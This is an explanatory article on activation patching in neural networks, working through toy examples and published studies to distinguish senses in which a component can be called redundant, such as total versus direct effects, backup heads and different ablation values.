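# Criteria for judging neural network components redundant by activation patching

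## Background: components, patching and what "redundant" can mean

Activation patching is an experimental method for studying what the parts of a neural network do. A network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. To patch a network, a researcher overwrites some of its activations partway through the computation, lets the remaining steps run, and compares the result with that of an undisturbed run. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the procedures a trained network has learned, mostly use patching to find the parts that matter for some behaviour.

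Researchers often overwrite a component's activation and find that the model's output does not change. This result can occur in several different situations, and the component has been called "redundant" in all of them, though the word is only sometimes correct.

### How a transformer builds up a prediction

Most of the relevant work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the vector has 768 entries. The model keeps one running vector for each token position, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*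 (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added.

Two kinds of component add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head assigns weights to the tokens up to the current position, collects information from their residual streams in proportion to those weights, and adds the resulting vector to the stream at the current position. Heads are the parts that move information between tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works within a single position. It computes many numbers from the stream, passes them through a nonlinear function, combines the results into one vector, and adds that vector back to the stream. Each of these numbers is the activation of one neuron, and an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

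GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the attention step of layer i as

x_i → x_i + Σ_j h_{i,j}(x_i),

where x_i is the residual stream that enters the layer and h_{i,j} is the function that head j computes from it. The MLP then adds its own vector to the result. After the last layer the model rescales the stream at the final position (the layer norm) and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides by the total.

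The additive design makes it easy for components to overlap or go unused. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so two of them can add the same vector, and later layers receive only the total. A head can also write into directions of the stream that no later component reads. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head works in a comparatively small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and that two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact.

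In activation patching, a component is any part of the network whose activation a researcher can replace separately. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) lists whole layers, attention heads and individual neurons as the usual sizes. The choice of size affects what one can conclude, because a layer may be indispensable even if no single neuron in it is.

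### One patch on one prompt

After the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary", the name that the second clause has not used. Wang and colleagues chose this kind of sentence for their study of GPT-2 small because a short rule solves it: list the names, strike out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a particular head in a late layer contributes to the answer. Following the procedure in Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the experiment goes like this:

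1. Choose a second prompt that differs from the first in the matter under study. "Alice and Bob went to the store; Charlie gave a drink to" keeps the grammar and changes every name.
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save the vector that the chosen head adds at the last position. This is the source run.
3. Run the model on the Mary-and-John prompt without interfering and record the logits. This is the clean run.
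4. Run the Mary-and-John prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, discard the head's own vector and add the saved one instead. Everything before that point is as it was in the clean run; the later layers compute their outputs from the altered stream.
5. Compare the new logits with those of the clean run.

The usual measure for the last step is the logit difference, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and that the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, because probabilities are proportional to exponentiated logits. If the head supplied the information that the answer is Mary, the logit difference should be smaller in the patched run.

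Measuring the logit difference between two names has two advantages over measuring the probability of one. First, it filters out parts of the model that do other work on this prompt, such as determining that a name should come next. A head that raises the logits of all names equally does not change the difference. Second, the logit difference depends almost linearly on the residual stream, so a vector that a head adds changes it by roughly the same amount regardless of what the other heads have added. Probabilities lack this property; Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

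The price is that the logit difference registers only two tokens out of the whole vocabulary. Imagine a model that gives Mary 0.6, John 0.1 and "the" 0.3, and a patch that turns this into 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. Mary is six times as probable as John both before and after, so the logit difference has not moved, yet the model's favourite word is now "the". A measure that catches such changes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

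D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)],

where the sum runs over all tokens t, p is the clean distribution and q the patched one. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In the invented example it comes to about 0.25. Its weakness is the reverse of the logit difference's: it also picks up shifts that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

Ablation is a kind of patching that doesn't need a second prompt. The researcher removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zeros or with its average activation. A transformer has no built-in "off" value for a component, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes, so every ablation needs a replacement value. Zero is adequate for the toy network that follows.

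### A toy network with three copies

Let the input be X = 1. Three components each copy it, so A = B = C = X. The output is

Y = min(1, A + B),

the smaller of 1 and A + B. Nothing reads C. For inputs of 0 and 1 the formula is a logical OR: Y is 1 as long as at least one of A and B is. With X = 1, these are the results of setting components to zero:

| Set to zero | A + B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 1 |
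| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

Someone who zeroed the three components one at a time would see no effect each time. If they then deleted every component that appeared redundant, they would delete all three, and the network would fail.

The activations of A, B and C do not distinguish them, since all three equal 1. The gradient, the rate at which Y responds to a small change in a component, does not distinguish A from C either. Because A + B is 2, well above the cap, a small change in A moves Y no more than the same change in C does. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove a general version of this with a construction close to the toy. Two components have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, but one of them takes over when a third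 part of the network fails and the other never does anything. Any score built from those three quantities gives both components the same value.

Distinguishing A from C requires a different experiment. One option is to zero B first and then zero each of the others in turn, which reduces Y to 0 for A but leaves it at 1 for C. Another is to patch in the opposite direction, starting from the input X = 0, where all activations and the output are 0, and writing a 1 into a single component. This raises Y to 1 if the component is A but has no effect if it is C. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same OR structure to argue that the two directions of patching are not symmetric.

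Trained models contain groups that behave like A and B. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons, each in a different layer of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six produced a median KL divergence of 4.99 on 8,000 sampled prompts ending in "an". The study's threshold for a disrupted prediction was 0.7. Removing six randomly chosen neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. A member of the group would therefore look much like a neuron uninvolved in this behavior if each were tested alone.

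### Four meanings of one word

The toy network is small enough to pull apart four properties that a blank result tends to run together.

A component is irrelevant if replacing it changes nothing, whatever else the researcher has removed. C is irrelevant because zeroing it makes no difference in any row of the table, but A is not, because zeroing it after B takes Y from 1 to 0. The condition is demanding because it covers every combination of removals. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, could test all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 2^144 subsets, which is too many to test.

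A component is a duplicate if it carries the same activation as another component. A, B and C are all duplicates of one another. This definition doesn't depend on how the network uses the activation. C has the same activation as A but cannot replace it, because no connection runs from C to Y.

A component is substitutable if another component can supply its effect. Y stays at 1 if either A or B is missing, because the other keeps it there. The two need not be duplicates. If B carried 3 instead of 1, removing either one would still leave Y at 1, because Y is capped at 1.

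The fourth property is being a backup, which means mattering little in the intact network but more once another component is removed. Zeroing B doesn't change the output while A is in place but eliminates it once A is removed, so B is a backup for A. By symmetry, A is also a backup for B.

In the toy example, the same two components are both substitutable and backups. If the output is instead Y = (A + B)/2, they are still substitutable but are no longer backups. Zeroing A lowers Y to 1/2, and doubling B brings it back to 1, so B can supply what A supplied. But zeroing B lowers Y by 1/2 whether or not A is present, so B does not become more important when A is removed, as a backup would. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measure substitution with this kind of adjustment. They remove one attention head, rescale another to whatever strength works best, and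 record what share of the damage disappears.

| Property | What has to hold | In the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | replacement changes nothing, whatever else is missing | C |
| Duplicate | another component has the same activation | A, B, C |
| Substitutable | another component can supply its effect | A, B |
| Backup | its importance grows once another component has gone | A, B |

Published work applies "redundant" to all four. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) count strongly correlated neurons as redundant, which is duplication up to a tolerance, and also explicitly include irrelevance to a task. Using correlation alone, they grouped BERT's neurons and kept one from each group at random, which let them drop 85% of the neurons with no loss of accuracy in classifiers trained on the rest. Wang and colleagues describe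 "redundant behavior" in GPT-2 small, including backup heads that copy the right name to the output only after the heads that normally do so are removed. Chen and colleagues use the term for substitution, calling internal states functionally redundant when they lead to similar responses downstream.

In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) call the term overloaded. They study channels, the parallel feature maps within a layer, in image classifiers. They distinguish how much information a channel carries about the correct class from whether other channels in the same layer can replace it. Removing a highly informative channel may barely harm performance because several others carry the same information, while removing a less informative one may do more harm because no other channel can replace it.

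Researchers who work on shortening language models use "redundant" in yet another sense. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a score for finding redundant layers, which equals one minus the average cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after a layer. A score near zero means the layer hardly changed the stream's direction. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) likewise labels late layers "idle" when this similarity exceeds 95%. The comparison doesn't involve the model's final output or a second component that might take over.

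These tests fall into two families, according to where in the network the researcher looks for a difference. Under a representation-level criterion, a component is redundant if replacing it leaves the activations after it unchanged, or if another component carries the same vector or information. Under a downstream-level criterion, a component is redundant if replacing it leaves the network's output or task performance unchanged, or if another component can perform its function.

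## What is held fixed when an activation is replaced

Both families of criteria compare a patched run with an unpatched one, so both depend on what else is allowed to change between the two runs. Researchers often describe patching as replacing one activation while holding the rest of the forward pass fixed. "Holding the rest fixed" can mean two things, and the same component can look redundant under one meaning and important under the other.

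On the first reading, the weights, the input and all activations before the patch stay the same, and the components after it run again on the altered residual stream. The experiment on the Mary-and-John prompt worked this way. On the second reading, the researcher also freezes the later components, so each adds the same vector as in the clean run.

### Total and direct effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, state the difference in the notation of causal inference. They treat the network as a causal model in which the input is the context u and every activation is a variable with a function that computes it. Let Z be the component under test, z its clean value, z′ the replacement, and Y the output measure, such as the logit difference. The operation do(Z = z′) swaps the function that computes Z for the constant z′, and Y(u | do(Z = z′)) is the output that results.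 The total effect is

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u).

For the direct effect, let M stand for all the other activations and m(u) for their clean values:

DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u).

Both numbers are negative when the replacement lowers the output.

The direct effect on the logits is cheap to compute because the residual stream is a sum. The model studied by McGrath and colleagues divides the final stream by a scale factor σ (the root mean square of its entries), then multiplies it by a fixed gain matrix G and the unembedding W_U. If the other components are frozen and σ keeps its clean value, every term of the sum cancels except the one under test. The change in the logit of token i is then

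[(z′ − z) G W_U / σ]_i,

which requires no further run of the model once z and z′ are known.

A component can matter a great deal and still have no direct effect. If it writes at an earlier token position, its vector reaches the final position only through a later attention head, and freezing that head blocks it. Direct effect also depends on depth. McGrath and colleagues ablated every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, whereas the last layers' effects were almost entirely direct, since few components come after them.

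The indirect effect is the part of the effect that travels through other components. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines it relative to a chosen set of intermediate variables, the mediators. The researcher leaves Z at its clean value and gives the mediators the values they would have had after the replacement. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if the contributions to the output are additive, but in general they need not, because a mediator's influence on the output may depend on whether Z is present.

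### A head with a stand-in

Suppose the scale factor stays constant, head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and everything else adds 1.0. A later head, B, adds nothing in the clean run but 1.7 when A's vector is missing.

| Run | A | B | Rest | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | |
| A removed, B recomputed | 0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| A removed, B frozen | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
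| A kept, B at the value it takes without A | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.7 | +1.7 |

The second row gives the total effect, the third the direct effect and the fourth the indirect effect through B. If a component counts as redundant when removing it has an effect of less than 0.5, A is redundant by its total effect but far from redundant by its direct effect.

The total effect measures what changes when A is deleted and the rest of the model runs as usual, so it is the right number to check before pruning. The direct effect measures how much of the clean run's answer came from A's own vector, which matters when explaining how the model got from the prompt to "Mary". Such an explanation should not omit A merely because B would have compensated for its deletion. Trained models do compensate in this way, a response known as self-repair.

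A component's direct effect can also be smaller than its total effect. For example, a head might detect which name occurs twice and write that information where only a later head reads it. Its direct effect on the logits is zero, but removing it may cause the full drop of 2.0. A small direct effect is therefore not enough to justify removing a component.

A researcher also can't tell from these two numbers alone why the effects differ. In a variant of the example, B adds −1.7 in the clean run, cancelling most of what A writes, and adds 0 once A is removed. The clean logit difference is now 1.3. Removing A brings it to 1.0 if B responds and to −0.7 if B is frozen, so the total effect is again −0.3 and the direct effect again −2.0. McGrath and colleagues call this pattern erasure. The network was already making little use of what A writes, and B does not replace it when A is removed. To distinguish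 erasure from replacement, a researcher has to look at what B contributes in the clean run.

### Patching a single path

Path patching lies between the two readings. It measures how much a component influences the output through a chosen route. In the version Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, the route runs from a sender head to one or more receivers:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save the activations of both.
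2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's activation from the second prompt and all other heads frozen. Record what the receivers would have received or computed under these conditions.
3. Run the original prompt once more. This time the sender keeps its clean value, the receivers get the recorded values, and everything after them responds normally.

Let R be the receivers, F the frozen components with clean values f(u), and r* the value of R recorded in the second step. The procedure computes

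r* = R(u | do(Z = z′, F = f(u))),

path effect = Y(u | do(R = r*)) − Y(u).

In the example with the stand-in, the result is +1.7 when B is the receiver and −2.0, the direct effect, when the receiver is the final state of the residual stream.

A receiver can be a single input to an attention head rather than the whole head. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with keys computed at the positions it can attend to, and the match sets its attention weights. A third input, the value, determines what the head copies. Wang and colleagues patched paths into the keys of GPT-2 small's induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They found that two earlier heads, one in layer 2 and one in layer 4, support the right answer through these keys. They also searched for heads that act through the induction heads' queries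 and found no significant effect. So whether one head matters to another can depend on which of the second head's inputs one examines.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layer functions, f₀ and f₁, whose output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x occurs four times, once for each path. Labelling the occurrences separately gives

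f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

To test the claim that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output, a researcher feeds a different input into x₃ and keeps the other three inputs the same. If the overall output does not change, f₀ is redundant as an input to f₁, though it may still affect the output through x₁. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that this construction is a deterministic version of Judea Pearl's path-specific effect.

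One test used a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Under one hypothesis, the value inputs of two induction heads in the second layer depended only on the token at the position being copied, and not on the first layer's heads. This hypothesis explained 64.1% of the effect, on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as treating the two induction heads as unimportant and 100% means the original loss on every example. Allowing the first-layer heads to pass on information about that same token raised the figure to 86.2%. The first-layer heads were therefore not redundant for these value inputs, and more than half of what the first hypothesis missed was information about a token that the induction heads could also read directly.

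### Freezing some components and not others

Papers differ in what they hold fixed when measuring a "direct effect". McGrath and colleagues hold everything else constant, including the normalization scale factor. Wang and colleagues freeze the other attention heads but let the MLPs and layer norm respond, so their direct effect includes any influence the sender's vector has through later MLPs.

Normalization alone can change a component's measured effect. In the example above, suppose that removing A shrinks the final stream and lowers σ to 0.9 of its clean value. Dividing by the smaller σ enlarges all remaining contributions, so with B frozen the logit difference is 1.0/0.9 ≈ 1.11 instead of 1.0. The measured effect of A falls from 2.0 to 1.89, although no other component has changed its output.

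The choice about MLPs can matter more. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, wanted to make a language model cheaper to run on long texts by giving most of its attention heads a faster, less exact form of attention. They had to find the heads that needed to keep the original form. Their model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 28 layers of 16 heads, 448 in all. For each head they took a prompt x containing a fact to retrieve and a prompt x′ in which another value of the same type and length replaced that fact. They then patched the head's output from x′ into the run on x and computed

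score = [m(x) − m(x; patched)] / [m(x) − m(x′)],

where m is a weighted average of logit differences over the tokens of the answer. A score near 0 means that the patch left the answer intact, and a score near 1 that it did as much damage as changing the whole prompt.

During the patched run they froze all later attention outputs, because later heads could otherwise compensate and hide the importance of the head under test. They left the later MLPs free so that the score would reflect how the rest of the network uses the head's contribution. The score therefore falls between a total effect and a strictly direct effect. In the worked example, the numerator for A is 2.0 if B is an attention head, but 0.3 if B is an MLP that behaves identically. The method prevents compensation only by later attention heads, and McGrath and colleagues found that in the later layers of their model much of the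 response to an ablation came from MLPs.

Tan and colleagues also guarded against the opposite error, discarding a head that acts only through other heads. They used path patching to trace which earlier heads feed the high-scoring ones, repeated the search from those earlier heads, and ranked each head by the larger of its two scores. With a threshold of 0.01, they classed 29 heads as critical for long-context retrieval. They considered the 407 heads that scored below 0.005 replaceable.

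They describe the score as a measure of causal necessity, which is too strong while later heads are frozen, because a model may perform well without a high-scoring head if another head compensates. A separate experiment shows more convincingly that the top heads were necessary for the task as a group. They replaced the outputs of several heads together, starting with the highest-ranked, and let the model generate answers with nothing frozen. Retrieval accuracy collapsed once the top few heads, about 1% of the total, were replaced, while replacing the same number of random heads did far less harm.

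### Clean and corrupted backgrounds

The experiments so far start from a clean run and take something away. A researcher can also start from a run on an altered prompt, the corrupted run, and put one clean activation into it. Write x for the clean prompt, x′ for the altered one, and z(x) and z(x′) for the component's values on them:

removal = Y(x | do(Z = z(x′))) − Y(x),

restoration = Y(x′ | do(Z = z(x))) − Y(x′).

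Removal tests whether a component is necessary for the clean answer, while restoration tests whether its clean value is sufficient to bring that answer back when the rest of the run is based on the wrong prompt. In the OR network from the background section, patching A or B alone has an effect only in restoration. The pattern reverses for an output that needs both, such as Y = min(A, B), where removing either component lowers Y from 1 to 0 but restoring only one leaves Y at 0. A restoration experiment that shows no effect is therefore weak evidence of redundancy, because the component may have an effect only when another is restored with it.

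Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the model. A restored activation carries everything earlier components computed from the clean prompt, and it helps only if later components can still use it.

A small experiment described in a forum post shows how much the background can matter. The model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and the post reports a single pair of prompts. Both prompts list "Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango" and then count off three of the fruits, so the model should name the remaining one. The clean prompt counts Peach, Orange and Grape, so the answer is Mango. The corrupted prompt counts Peach, Mango and Grape, so the answer is Orange. The measure, logit(Mango) − logit(Orange), was +9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one.

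Copying the clean output of layer 12's attention into the corrupted run recovered 79.9% of the gap between the two runs' logit differences, enough to switch the answer to Mango. By the restoration test, this layer's attention is nearly sufficient. But zeroing all 16 of its heads in the clean run left 92.6% of the logit difference, so the layer's attention was nearly expendable in that run. The same ablation in the corrupted run moved the logit difference from −10.72 to +0.08, leaving the model with almost no preference between the two fruits.

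The post interprets this as redundancy that corruption removes. There is a simpler explanation, because the corrupted prompt is also a valid prompt with its own right answer. The clean prompt counts the fruits in their original order, so a model could reach Mango by repeating "Grape and Mango" from the first list. That shortcut gives the wrong answer on the corrupted prompt, where the model has to work out which fruit is missing. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and one pair of prompts can't establish much about the model in general. But the experiment does show that layer 12's attention can be dispensable on one input and essential on another that differs by a single word, so a claim of redundancy has to specify the inputs it covers.

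### Actual causes

Philosophers and computer scientists face a similar choice about what to hold fixed when they ask whether one particular event caused another. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the answers from those fields could help settle whether to attribute an output to the component that acted or to those that compensate after its removal.

The obvious test for a cause, whether the effect would have occurred without it, can fail. Halpern (2015) recalls a standard example in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, yet most people would say that her throw broke it.

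Halpern's modified definition deals with this by allowing some variables to be held at their actual values. In a given causal model and context, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ under three conditions:

- X = x and φ both occur.
- There is a set W of other variables, and an alternative value x′, such that φ fails when X is set to x′ and every variable in W is held at the value it actually had.
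- X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The set W may be empty. In the bottle example, W contains one variable, whether Billy's rock hits. Its actual value was 0, because the bottle had already broken. If we hold it at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if we remove only his throw, the bottle still breaks for every choice of W.

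In the worked example, head A corresponds to Suzy and B to Billy's rock. Let φ be the outcome that the logit difference is at least 2.5, which is 0.5 below its clean value of 3.0. Removing A alone lowers the logit difference to 2.7, so φ still holds. Removing A while holding B at its actual contribution of 0 lowers it to 1.0, so φ fails. By Halpern's definition, A's activation is therefore an actual cause of φ, even though its total effect of 0.3 is below the 0.5 threshold.

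The definition covers both readings of "held fixed" and the cases between them. An empty W gives the total-effect test, and a W containing all the other components gives the direct-effect test. A component counts as a cause if the outcome fails under at least one choice of W, and sometimes only an intermediate choice works. Suppose an early head contributes nothing directly to the answer but supplies a middle head, which adds 2.0, and a late head adds 1.7 whenever the middle head's vector is missing. The early head has a total effect of −0.3 and a direct effect of 0, so it would count as redundant under both tests at a threshold of 0.5. Its importance appears only if the researcher freezes the late head and lets the middle one respond.

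Freezing does not have this effect when the components are already active together. Halpern discusses a forest fire in which lightning struck and someone dropped a match, and either alone would have started the fire. The OR network has the same structure. With B held at its actual value of 1, removing A changes nothing, so A alone is not a cause of Y = 1. A and B together are a cause, and each is part of it, while the unread copy C is not part of any cause. Under earlier versions of the definition, by Halpern and Pearl, A and B are each causes individually because W can take values it did not actually have. In a patching experiment, that corresponds to removing B before testing A.

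Erasure is a harder case. If B adds −1.7 only because A is present, then freezing B and removing A produces a large drop, so under the modified definition A is a cause of an output it barely improved. In a similar example from Halpern, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If the poison is held fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Halpern regards this verdict as arguably wrong and avoids it by considering how normal the imagined situation is. This remedy is hard to apply to a network, where freezing one component while removing another creates an artificial state in every example.

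Halpern claims that the definition is useful but does not claim to prove it correct. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve other definitions and recommends one of them instead.

Applying the modified definition exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets W doubles with each added variable. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses the definition to find which input features caused a network's prediction. In 68.7% of the paper's cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause. The paper's algorithm, which rules out many candidate sets at a time, found all minimal causes within three minutes per case in causal models of up to 28 variables, but Qwen3-1.7B has 448 attention heads.

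## Which value replaces the activation

The formulas for total and direct effects both contain z′, the value that replaces the component's own, but the researcher has to choose it. The same neurons can be judged necessary when z′ is zero and redundant when it is an average.

### Five kinds of replacement

Let a(x) be the component's activation on input x. Zero ablation replaces a(x) with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with μ, the average of a(x) over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses a(x′), where x′ is an input drawn at random from such a set. Counterpart replacement, used in the Mary-and-John experiment, also uses a(x′), but the researcher constructs x′ to match x in everything except the feature under study. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant a* that degrades the model's performance least on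 average.

These replacements remove different things. Split the activation into a part that is the same on every input and a part that varies:

a(x) = μ + d(x).

Zero ablation removes both μ and d(x). Mean ablation removes d(x) and keeps μ. Resampling also keeps μ but replaces d(x) with another input's d(x′). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. This helps isolate a narrow task because general processing, such as grammar, stays in place.

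| Replacement | Value written | What "no effect" shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the network does not need the signal at all on these inputs |
| Mean | μ | it does not need the signal's variation across the reference set |
| Resample | a(x′), x′ random | it does not need that variation, and another input's value does not mislead it |
| Counterpart | a(x′), x′ matched to x | it does not need this component to register the difference between the two prompts |
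| Optimal | a* | some constant serves as well as the component |

Deleting an attention head has the same effect as zeroing its output. Finding no effect under zero ablation therefore supports deleting the head, while the same finding under mean ablation supports only replacing it with a fixed vector.

Replacing an activation with its value on a counterpart prompt gives the narrowest result, because it tests only for information that differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt identifies those that handle the language. A component that registers only that the answer is a country has the same activation on "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe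 Biden is the leader of", so patching it between those prompts changes nothing, however much the model relies on it.

A counterpart can also leave useful information in place. Li and Janson call a replacement total if its value is statistically independent of x, and partial otherwise. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterpart replacement is partial, because the researcher builds x′ from x and the two usually share most of their words.

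### Twelve neurons that pass one test and fail another

An experiment by Yavuz shows how much the results of two replacements can differ. After three worked examples, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the logit difference between the two letters and called it the margin. All interventions acted at the last token of the prompt.

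Yavuz selected twelve MLP neurons from layers 14 and 21 by how much damage zeroing them did. Six had the largest measured effects, and the other six had the next largest effects according to a gradient-based estimate. Zeroing all twelve lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons, matched for layer, left it essentially unchanged. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten questions that had not been used in the selection.

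Yavuz then gave the twelve neurons the values they took on other capital questions. The median change in the margin was zero when the two questions had the same correct letter and about 1% when the correct letters differed. Replacing the neurons' values with their means over other capital questions also had almost no effect.

The activations explain the disagreement. The neurons had a median magnitude of 2.53, but their median deviation from their own average on the other questions was 0.12, so zeroing a typical neuron shifts it about twenty times as far as replacing it with its mean. If the margin fell in proportion to the shift, a 27% loss under zeroing would correspond to about 1% under mean replacement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) likewise describes zero, mean and resample ablation as doses of different sizes along one axis.

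The two tests are consistent because the model depends on the nearly constant signal from these neurons, but not on the small differences in that signal between one capital question and another. The neurons are therefore redundant as a source of information about which capital is correct.

The random-neuron control could not reveal this, because it changes only which neurons the researcher zeroes. It rules out that zeroing any twelve neurons in those layers would lower the margin, but it can't separate the constant part of the selected neurons' signal from the varying part, since zeroing removes both. The selection procedure also made a constant signal more likely. It scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the margin's gradient, so a neuron with a large, steady activation can score highly even if it carries no information about the question. Yavuz recommends adding a content-matched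 control, which uses the same neurons but replaces their values with values from other inputs.

The experiment is small, and its conclusion covers only variation among capital questions in one format. The neurons might signal that the prompt asks for a capital, or that the answer should be a letter. Values from other capital questions would preserve either signal, but values from a different kind of prompt might remove it. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions, values from other questions did disrupt the answers.

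*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few unusually large entries in the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B and 13B that vary little between inputs relative to their size. Based on experiments that set these entries to zero or to their means, the paper concluded that they act as "fixed but important biases".

### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson wanted to measure how well a model could perform without a component's information about the input x. They distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information about x that later layers would have used, and only this damage measures what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The replacement may make the model treat x as another input, or it may conflict with the other components and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

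Their remedy is to choose the constant that minimises the expected loss after replacement:

a* = argmin_a g(a), where g(a) = E_x[ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ].

M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; a) is its output when the component has value a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. In the experiments on names, L is the KL divergence. There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

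No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than replacing the activation with a*. A total ablation replaces the activation with a random value A that is independent of x. Its expected loss is the average of g(A) over the distribution of A, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which A is constant.

If zero, mean or resample ablation of a component has no effect by this measure, optimal ablation on the same inputs has none either. The reverse doesn't hold, because zeroing a component that is redundant under optimal ablation can still cause damage.

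Optimal ablation can give a much smaller loss than other replacement methods. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They attribute all of the excess to spoofing. For zero ablation, however, the excess includes the loss from removing a constant that the later layers rely on, as in Yavuz's neurons. Deleting the component also causes that loss, unless the constant is added back.

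### States the network does not normally reach

A replacement value can create an effect by putting later layers into a state that normal inputs don't produce. Suppose a component's activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half. Only one later neuron reads it, and that neuron activates only for values between 4 and 6, so it stays inactive on normal inputs. Zeroing the component changes nothing, and neither does resampling, which gives either 0 or 10. But mean ablation sets the activation to 5, a value it never normally takes. This activates the later neuron and may change the output, making the component look important.

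Even a value close to the normal range can do damage that has little to do with what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers that combine attention with state-space blocks, a recurrent alternative to attention. Replacing a block's output with its mean adds the difference between the mean and the actual output to the residual stream. They also added this difference vector with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place but bears no relation to what the block computed.

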